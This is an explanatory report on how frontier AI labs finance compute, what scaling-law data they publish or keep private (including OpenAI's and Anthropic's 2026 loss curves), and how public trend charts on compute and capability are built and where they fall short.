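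Lenders need such promises because they have little to gain if the lab does very well. Someone who lends $100 for a year at 8.5% gets back $108.50 at best. If the loan would otherwise be worthless, the lender breaks even only when repayment is at least 92% likely, compared with 40% for the lab and the chip maker in the second game. If the lender could recover $60 by selling the racks, the threshold would fall to about 82%. A guarantee from a company with Broadcom's record lowers it much further, which attracts lenders who are far from certain about AI.

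The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts. Lenders provided the money before construction began. Fluidstack, a company that runs data centres, rents the finished buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the lenders' losses. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York, the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% interest. Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares in exchange for its support.

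The first racks were being installed by August 2026. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $47 billion in May, about five times the rate when it made the plan. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. But the example it uses turned out well, and lenders might behave differently after seeing a lab miss its forecast.

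The deal also makes future ones easier, including for Anthropic's rivals. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone describe it as the first transaction on a platform that should finance more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs through 2028. Epoch AI expects later loans to become larger and cheaper if the first ones perform well, so Anthropic would make it easier for OpenAI to borrow by paying its own rent on time.

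### How fast the capacity is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between two generations of Nvidia chips.

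Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the total computing power of AI chips had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the total. The total has grown faster than the 2.5 times a year at which sales are growing because it includes the boom of 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will slow towards 2.5 times a year, and it would return to 3.3 only if suppliers sped up again.

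Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that labs relied on in 2023.

Most of this equipment goes into data centres that a few large companies pay for. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, as Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates. Their forecasts for the whole year rose between January and October:

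| Company | Forecast in January 2026 | Forecast in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

These sums cover all capital spending, including some unrelated to AI. Microsoft's October figure is $5 billion lower than its July forecast because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity it had budgeted for, not because it wanted fewer data centres. In the second game, a company that expands alone runs this risk that its partners will not be ready.

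This spending is growing faster than the companies' earnings. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by these four and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they have to draw on savings or outside investors, so the expectations of people outside the industry matter more.

Suppliers are also responding to existing demand. In April, Axios reported that even record spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand. A cloud company with customers waiting has good reason to build, whatever it thinks of scaling laws. But a data centre ordered now may take two or three years to open, so the company also has to believe that customers will still be waiting when it does.

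### What Anthropic has promised, and what its customers have

Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 left the total of its commitments blank, so readers added up the contracts themselves. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counted $567 billion, Kahn counted as much as $750 billion including chip leases, and Mowshowitz counted $800 billion. Anthropic then gave higher totals in two amendments, $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure.

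Anthropic does not owe all of this unconditionally. Some $213.8 billion of the earlier total was subject to conditions or rights to terminate, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The four largest cloud agreements in the October filing, as Zinner describes them, show how much the terms vary:

| Supplier | Amount | Runs to | Anthropic's way out |
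|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, after an initial period that ends in early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | After a serious breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it never delivered |

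The November amendment raised the minimum Anthropic owes Google to $121.3 billion. Anthropic owes its minimums to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, subject to some adjustments. This obligation is a stronger version of the promise that lowered the chip maker's threshold from 0.4 to 0.25, but it protects the suppliers only as long as Anthropic can pay.

Google and SpaceXAI also train frontier models, so the two games overlap. When Anthropic scales, these companies face a stronger competitor but also collect the rent it pays for computing power. Google DeepMind may lose customers to Claude while Google's cloud business profits from running it. Google therefore has less reason than Lab B in the first game to want its rival to hold back.

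According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion a year at that rate. If revenue stopped growing, it would fall slightly short of the first year's payments, even before salaries. But revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third.

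Anthropic's customers have committed to much less than Anthropic has, and they can leave at any time. Kahn reports that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. In June, customers had signed up for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet delivered. Anthropic is offering large customers lower prices to get them to sign fixed multi-year deals, which would shift some of its own commitments to them.

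So far these customers have mainly used their freedom to buy more. Rijo notes that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. Some are unhappy with the results, though. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that the consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that the value they had expected from AI "didn't arrive".

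A shared forecast can lead labs, chip makers and lenders to expand together, and their expansion produces the capacity they forecast. But the payoff of 5 that each receives in the second game ultimately comes from customers, who have not had to make a comparable commitment and can judge each model after it is released.

### Suppliers who fund their own customers

Some suppliers invest in the lab themselves instead of waiting for its customers' money. In the spring of 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and Amazon bought about $5 billion, according to Zinner. Google also agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions including revenue targets. Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under its agreements with Amazon. Both companies sell Anthropic computing capacity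 and buy its models for their own use or products.

This can look circular. Suppose Amazon pays Anthropic $5 billion for shares, and Anthropic pays Amazon $5 billion for compute. Amazon reports $5 billion of sales, Anthropic gets to use a data centre, and no outside customer has paid for any of it. A chip maker or lender who sees Amazon's sales may take them as evidence of demand and decide to expand. In the second game, that would raise everyone's estimate of p above the threshold, even though no one had learned anything new about customers.

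The same deal can also be ordinary vendor finance. Car makers lend people money to buy cars, which doesn't mean the demand for cars is imaginary. An established supplier with good credit can raise money more cheaply than a young company, and it profits from the extra sales. The arrangement makes sense if the customer's own income is growing fast enough to take over the payments, as Anthropic's has been.

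The sums favour the second reading, at least for Anthropic. Google and Amazon have bought shares in 2026 and offered further money, for a total of $50 billion. Anthropic has to spend at least $231.3 billion with the two of them, so their money could cover little more than a fifth of that. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic has only about $10 billion less on hand than the $141 billion it has raised, so it cannot have used much of Google's and Amazon's money to pay them. Customers have paid for most of the compute so far, although Google, Amazon and Microsoft are among those customers.

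The loan for the TPU racks is more ambiguous. Outside investors lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, which they would probably not have done if they thought the demand was not real. But that is only 13% of the debt. Broadcom, which was selling the chips, backed the other 87%, and nobody can tell how much of that lenders would have provided without its backing.

The conditions on the money that Google and Amazon have not yet provided matter more for the future. Amazon's money depends on computing capacity, so it can continue for a while even if customers lose interest. Google can defer the part that depends on revenue targets if Anthropic misses them. Anthropic has beaten such targets in the past and had drawn none of this money by the end of June. It would want the money most after a bad year, but Google could then hold it back.

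## What labs publish about scaling and what they keep private

A lab's lenders and chip suppliers want to know how much better its next model will be. Loss curves are the most direct evidence, and the leading labs used to publish theirs but largely stopped in 2023. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released new curves twelve days apart, but both plotted loss against the date and left out the compute.

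### From open curves to closed ones

Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu published power laws for deep learning in 2017, about two years before OpenAI did. They trained models to translate, to predict text and to recognise images and speech, using increasingly large sets of examples. In each case the error fell as a power of the number of examples. On a log-log plot, a better model design lowered the line but did not make it steeper. Hestness and colleagues suggested that companies could use such curves to set accuracy targets and to decide how much data and hardware to buy.

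In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI extended scaling laws to model size and compute, and published all the exponents and constants. A few months later, OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave the model's size, the amount of text it was trained on and the share from each source. A competitor with enough chips could build a similar model from that description, as Meta did in 2022.

OpenAI's GPT-4 report of March 2023 was much less open. In it, OpenAI showed that it had correctly forecast the model's loss, but withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and methods, citing competition and safety. The graph of the forecast shows compute only relative to GPT-4's total, so readers can't tell how many operations the training took. The report also gives the form of the curve without the three constants that OpenAI fitted, so readers can't use it to predict their own results.

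Google's May 2023 report on PaLM 2 left out the model's size, and the leading closed labs have rarely disclosed the size of their models since.

### What DeepMind gave its rivals

DeepMind's Chinchilla paper of 2022 had an unusually clear effect on competitors, because it told them that their models were too large for the amount of text they were using. The number of training tokens per parameter shows who took the advice:

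| Model | Developer and year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind, 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| PaLM | Google, 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind, 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| LLaMA | Meta, 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 |
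| Llama 3.1 | Meta, 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |

Google announced PaLM within days of the Chinchilla paper, too late for the paper's findings to change the model. A year later, Meta's largest LLaMA model nearly matched Chinchilla in size and amount of training text. For PaLM 2, Google repeated the Chinchilla experiment and also found that model size and training text should grow together. The largest PaLM 2 model was smaller than PaLM but used more training compute.

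DeepMind's Chinchilla paper gave rivals the results of experiments that DeepMind had paid for. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI read the results of about 240 training runs off a chart in the paper and refitted its formula. They found that the published constants described the runs poorly and that the error margins were far too narrow, since margins that tight would have required more than 600,000 runs. One of the DeepMind researchers later traced the errors to fitting software that had stopped before it reached the best fit.

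The main change was in the exponent for training text, which rose from 0.28 to 0.37. With the new constants, the best split of Gopher's budget is about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly the model DeepMind built. A lab could have matched Gopher's loss with 53% of Gopher's compute, rather than the 27% the published formula implies.

The mistake remained in one of the field's best-known papers for two years. Epoch AI could find it only because DeepMind had published a chart of its training runs, and outsiders can't check scaling curves that labs keep private.

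### Labs that release their weights

Some labs let anyone download their models' weights, the trained values of the parameters. These labs have less reason to keep model size secret, since anyone with the files can count the parameters. Several still publish scaling results.

Meta did its own small runs before training Llama 3.1 in 2024. The largest used 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and Meta extended the curve 3,800-fold to its full compute budget. The optimum on that curve was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion. In the same year the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that the best split of compute between model size and training data depends on the quality of the text, and that more of the compute should go into a larger model when the text is better. A lab therefore can't simply copy a rival's scaling constants unless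 it also has the rival's data.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese lab, published a scaling curve for sparse models when it released Kimi K2 in 2025. A sparse model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Moonshot found that using one in 48 experts instead of one in eight cut the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 1.69.

Reinforcement learning has a published scaling curve too. Khatri and colleagues, from Meta and several universities, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to measure it for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). A model's success rate followed an S-shape as compute grew, rising quickly and then levelling off at a ceiling. Some changes to the training recipe raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model reach it with less compute. This curve differs from the pretraining power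 law, so a lab that moves its budget from pretraining to reinforcement learning cannot assume that the power law still applies.

### Why a company publishes or stays silent

Researchers want credit for their discoveries, so a lab that forbids them to publish has more trouble hiring. A lab that has published a correct forecast can also cite it when raising money from investors. A rich lab loses little by publishing a general law, because a poor competitor can do little with a recipe that requires hundreds of millions of dollars of compute.

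The details are more valuable to rivals. A lab that knows a competitor's scaling exponent knows how much the competitor will gain from its next data centre. The mixture of training text may be even more valuable, since better data helped more than better model designs in Patel and Han's small runs. Even news of a failed run is useful, since a rival who hears of it can avoid paying for the same failure.

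In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR study internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions existed and to say whether its findings depended on them, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing.

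Investors and suppliers mainly need to believe that larger runs bring predictable improvements, and the general shape of the scaling curve is enough to persuade them. Competitors need the curve's constants, which a lab can keep private while publishing the shape, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

A lab also chooses when to publish. If it announces the forecasts that came true and says nothing about disappointing runs, outsiders will be more confident than its own staff. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved for almost three years, and the company published the figures only after the loss had started falling fast again. Investors had to make decisions without those figures in the meantime, though the timing doesn't prove that OpenAI was trying to look good.

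### What outsiders work out anyway

Larger models cost more to run, so a model's price is a clue to its size. In February 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 at $75 per million input tokens, thirty times the price of GPT-4o, and outsiders concluded that it was much larger. Price is only a rough guide, because it also includes a profit margin that outsiders can't see.

Staff who change jobs take what they know with them. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so someone who knows why a training run failed can be working for a rival within weeks.

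Outsiders can also follow a lab's progress through test scores. A recent entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a LessWrong thread that began that year, separates the best public scores by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's also doubled, but only in late 2025. Many people attributed the later acceleration to AI agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic was just getting the gain from reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. The scores alone can't settle this because they don't show what either company changed.

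Executives also reveal some information. gw based the account of OpenAI's lost years partly on a remark by Greg Brockman, the company's president, who described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud appeared almost exactly where OpenAI's loss curve bends, and gw thinks METR should have discussed this explanation in its analysis of the curve. But gw arrived at the explanation after seeing the bend, which is much easier than predicting it.

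### OpenAI's curve

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI had measured them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. Pachocki conceded that the figures help competitors judge OpenAI's progress, but he considered shared safety measures more urgent. He also proposed that labs agree on limits based on loss.

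机器之心 gives several of the values, together with each model's score on Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The third column converts the loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct next token:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
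| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 46.7% | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48.1% | Anthropic has no score |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss fell by only 0.002 while the score rose by 22 points. Most of that rise came from reinforcement learning, whose effects pretraining loss does not measure.

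Cotra and Denain fitted two lines to these losses, leaving out the unreleased model. The lines meet in February 2026, and the second is about seven times as steep as the first. The drop from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken six and a half years at the earlier rate and takes 11 months at the later one. The estimated acceleration depends on how the lines are drawn. METR puts it at four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

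### Anthropic's curve

Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures. He quoted Nathan Calvin, who had no inside information but suspected that METR's redacted evidence included such figures. Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Kaplan (2026) wrote that labs rarely share this kind of data and released Anthropic's curve in return for OpenAI's. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling study, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. If Calvin was right, Anthropic had treated these figures as secret a month earlier and published them after OpenAI, its main rival, had published its own.

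These are the values that 机器之心 reports:

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225 |

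Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale, has a loss of 0.237. In August, Anthropic had an unreleased model with a loss almost as low. Customers and competitors who judge the company by its products therefore learn of its progress some months late.

From Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the loss fell by about 0.018 a year. From April to November 2026, counting the unreleased models, it fell by about 0.043 a year, or 2.4 times as fast. According to Techkoll, METR also sees a faster fall at Anthropic in 2026, though the change is less distinct than at OpenAI. It is less distinct partly because Anthropic's loss kept declining in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

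Both curves now fall by roughly 17% a year, relative to their levels at the start of the steep stretch. The match may be a coincidence, because the companies used different test sets, each with its own unknown floor. For the same reason, the lower numbers in Anthropic's table don't show that its models predict text better than OpenAI's.

### Whether the bend is real

Mowshowitz doubts Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact, but allows that it is possible. A change of tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, could distort the curve. Suppose a model's losses on a file add up to 900 and the tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens. The average loss is 0.90. A newer tokenizer with a larger vocabulary might cut the same file into 950 tokens, and a model that predicted the whole file equally well would then average about 0.95. OpenAI moved to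 a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph may not correct for the change. If it doesn't, GPT-4o would look worse than it was, which could explain part of the flat stretch. This error could not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again, to one with a smaller vocabulary.

The small test set is another possible source of error. Every model predicts the same passages, so an unusually hard passage raises all the losses and affects the differences between models less than the losses themselves. But a small sample of one company's code may not represent text, or even code, in general.

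Ord has also raised the objection that recent models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code might fall faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tested this on 19 models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured their losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for the different tokenizers. Models that did well on one kind of text generally did well on the others. A formula that predicts a model's capability score from its loss and release date also worked about equally well with each kind of text.

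This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't refute it. Ivanov had no access to OpenAI's closed models. The agreement was also strongest when Ivanov combined several data sets of each kind and less consistent between single data sets, while OpenAI's curve is based on only one.

Anthropic's curve is better evidence against an artefact, because a quirk of OpenAI's sample could not have made Anthropic's loss fall faster in the same year. However, a shift towards code at both companies could have done so if Anthropic's test set also contains a lot of code.

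Two capability indices, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no break in early 2026, when you might expect one if the loss really bent then. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, even though that was in the middle of OpenAI's flat years.

METR researchers offered a possible explanation on 5 December, in a note they describe as less thoroughly reviewed than METR's reports. A model's loss measures how well it predicts one token, but a model working on a task writes thousands of tokens, and models differ in how much they gain from writing more. If the explanation is right, OpenAI's models improved mainly at using many tokens until 2025 and mainly at predicting each one after that, while their overall ability rose fairly steadily. The idea fits both mismatches, though the researchers proposed it after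 seeing them.

### Why neither curve is a scaling law

Even if every measurement is sound, the two curves are scaling trends. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Assuming no loss floor, a fall of that size takes 31 times the compute with the 2020 exponent of 0.05, or 5.6 times with an exponent of 0.10. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which exponent is closer to the truth or how much of the fall came from compute. If the exponent is 0.05 and OpenAI used three times as much compute, then better data and methods had the same effect as another tenfold increase in compute.

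Raschka wished for the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. That graph would answer part of this, since it would show how much larger OpenAI's runs became. It would not show the exponent, because each model on the graph came from a different recipe. To show the exponent, OpenAI would have to publish the losses of several models of different sizes trained in the same way, as it did in 2020. The labs almost certainly have such data. Kaplan says that labs can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

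Kaplan also thinks that the compute used in a single run has become a poor guide to a model's ability. According to 机器之心's account of the argument, methods have improved so quickly that a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in one run. Compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, but much of it goes into experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders cannot see inside AI labs and gives a snapshot of how the company divides its compute among such uses. Investors can't tell from that snapshot what each use returns.

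The industry knows the general shape of the pretraining curve, but each closed lab keeps private the current slope of its own curve against compute. A lender deciding whether to finance another $10 billion of chips needs that slope to estimate how much the chips will improve the lab's models. Without it, the lender has to trust the lab or rely on outside measurements of finished models.

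## Public trend data as common knowledge

Anyone can look up roughly how fast AI is growing, because a few organisations estimate it from outside the labs and publish the results. Their best-known charts track the compute used to train models, the length of the tasks models can complete, and an overall score for ability. Labs, suppliers and lenders can see the same charts, and each knows that the others can. A public chart can therefore affect their plans in a way that the same facts, learned privately, would not.

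### Counting compute from outside

One of the earliest of these charts came from a lab. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the compute used for well-known results since 2012, from the image classifier AlexNet to the Go program AlphaGo Zero. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. At the Moore's law pace of one doubling every two years, it would have grown about sevenfold. OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them, and thought it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue" in the short term.

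When a paper described its model in enough detail, the researchers counted the operations directly. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their theoretical speed. They could use both methods for AlexNet, and the results differed by only 7%. They generally aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true value.

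The slope of such a chart depends a lot on which models go into it. OpenAI chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate it. Researchers who later repeated the exercise with a wider selection of models from 2012 to 2022 found that compute doubled every 5.7 months. That is growth of about 4.3 times a year, compared with 11.5 times in OpenAI's chart. Some of the gap may come from the later years and some from OpenAI's preference for unusually large runs.

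Epoch AI now maintains the most widely used data, a database of over 3,700 models. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is four to six times a year. Over three years, compute would grow 64-fold at the low end of that interval and 216-fold at the high end.

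Many of the analyses use only "notable" models, which Epoch AI defines as state-of-the-art, highly cited or historically significant. This works well enough at the frontier, but Epoch AI says the true number of models far below it could easily be four times higher than the projections.

### Estimating the compute behind Grok 4

xAI, the company that released Grok 4 in 2025, did not publish the model's training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how to work out such a figure from hardware:

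compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is typically 30–50% in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million hours of H100 time, which is the same as 100,000 chips running for 103 days. An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in the 16-bit number format that labs commonly use. At 40% utilisation, the sum is

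246,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

With 30% utilisation the estimate is 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and with 50% it is 4.4 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Epoch AI publishes a higher figure, about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. xAI could have reached that figure with 57% utilisation, or by doing part of the work with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast.

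The figure of 246 million hours is a bigger problem than utilisation. It comes from what Epoch AI knows about the previous model, Grok 3, and an assumption about how far xAI scaled up from it. That assumption relies largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI calls "often vague".

Epoch AI is 90% confident that the true value is within a factor of 3 of estimates it marks "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". Its example of a speculative estimate is GPT-4, for which it relied on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. Its central estimate of GPT-4's training compute is 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the interval runs from 6.8 × 10<sup>23</sup>, slightly more than Gopher used, to 6.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, more than Grok 4 used.

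When Epoch AI has no usable information about a model's hardware, it infers the model's compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it already knew and was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of 4.6 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2. It used the method for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among others. These estimates are not evidence that more compute brings better scores, because they were derived from the scores, and Epoch AI advises leaving them out of such analyses.

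The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates if their errors are independent. If the compute estimate at one end of a six-year line is wrong by a factor of three, the annual growth rate changes from 5x to about 4.2x or 6x. But if outsiders overestimate the compute used for all the recent closed models, the line is too steep.

Extending the trend in training compute from Grok 4 at five times a year gives about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by the end of 2026. But Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than a fiftieth of that amount. This doesn't refute the trend, which is supposed to track the largest runs, because other labs may have trained much larger models. Still, an investor who assumed that every frontier model needs a run as large as the trend predicts would have been badly wrong about Anthropic.

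### Turning test results into trend lines

Customers pay for what a model can do, and compute is only an input to that. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with other researchers at METR, proposed measuring ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model is expected to complete half the time.

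To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If h is the horizon and t is the time a person needs, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>)

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. For a model with a horizon of two hours and b = 1, it is 80% on half-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks.

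METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's time horizon measures task difficulty, and that models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. People often misread the horizon as the time a model can work by itself. In March 2025 the best models had horizons of around 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

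The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, solves a different problem. Benchmarks quickly become too easy, so researchers can't use one test to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, joined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models onto one scale. They assumed that each model has a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is then

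score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>)

The index can compare two models that never took the same test by using a third model that took both. Suppose a = 1 for both tests. Model A scores 88% on an easy test, so its capability is 2 units above that test's difficulty. Model B scores 50% on a hard test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. The third model scores 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one, which puts it 1 unit above the easy test and 1 unit below the hard one. The hard test is therefore 2 units harder than the easy one, and A and B are equally capable. The real index applies the same method to hundreds of scores at once and finds the values that fit them best.

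The units are arbitrary, but on the current scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

### Where the measurements run out

METR's tasks are no longer long enough to measure the best models, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how this affected one forecast. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra guessed 24. By early March, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra already thought the forecast was much too conservative. But the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so readers can't tell from the dot on the chart alone whether progress was on trend or far ahead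 of it.

A few tasks can also shift the trend line a lot. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the models it discusses, so a model that solves one or two more gets a noticeably longer time horizon. Many of these tasks are in cybersecurity and machine learning. Labs already train models in these areas for commercial reasons, so the chart measures the abilities they have worked hardest on.

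Even a straight line on the chart need not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

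*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR has tried to fix the shortage of hard tasks by including much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff did not find a single one useful. People have to mark work of this kind, which is slower than having a computer check whether a program runs and leaves more room for disagreement.

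The ECI has the same problem with its hardest benchmarks, and a high score doesn't guarantee good office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is expected because METR says its tasks are much cleaner than real jobs. Naam's comparison is a better argument against planning a business around an extrapolated chart than against the original measurements.

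The two capability charts both rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so someone who treats their agreement as independent confirmation will be too confident. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that labs can easily train models in these fields because they can check answers automatically.

### Why it matters that everyone can see the chart

Suppose a chip maker and a lender each hire a consultant, and both consultants privately report that training compute will grow fivefold next year. The chip maker and the lender now believe the same thing, but neither knows that the other does. The chip maker may still worry that the lender won't lend, and that nobody could then afford the chips.

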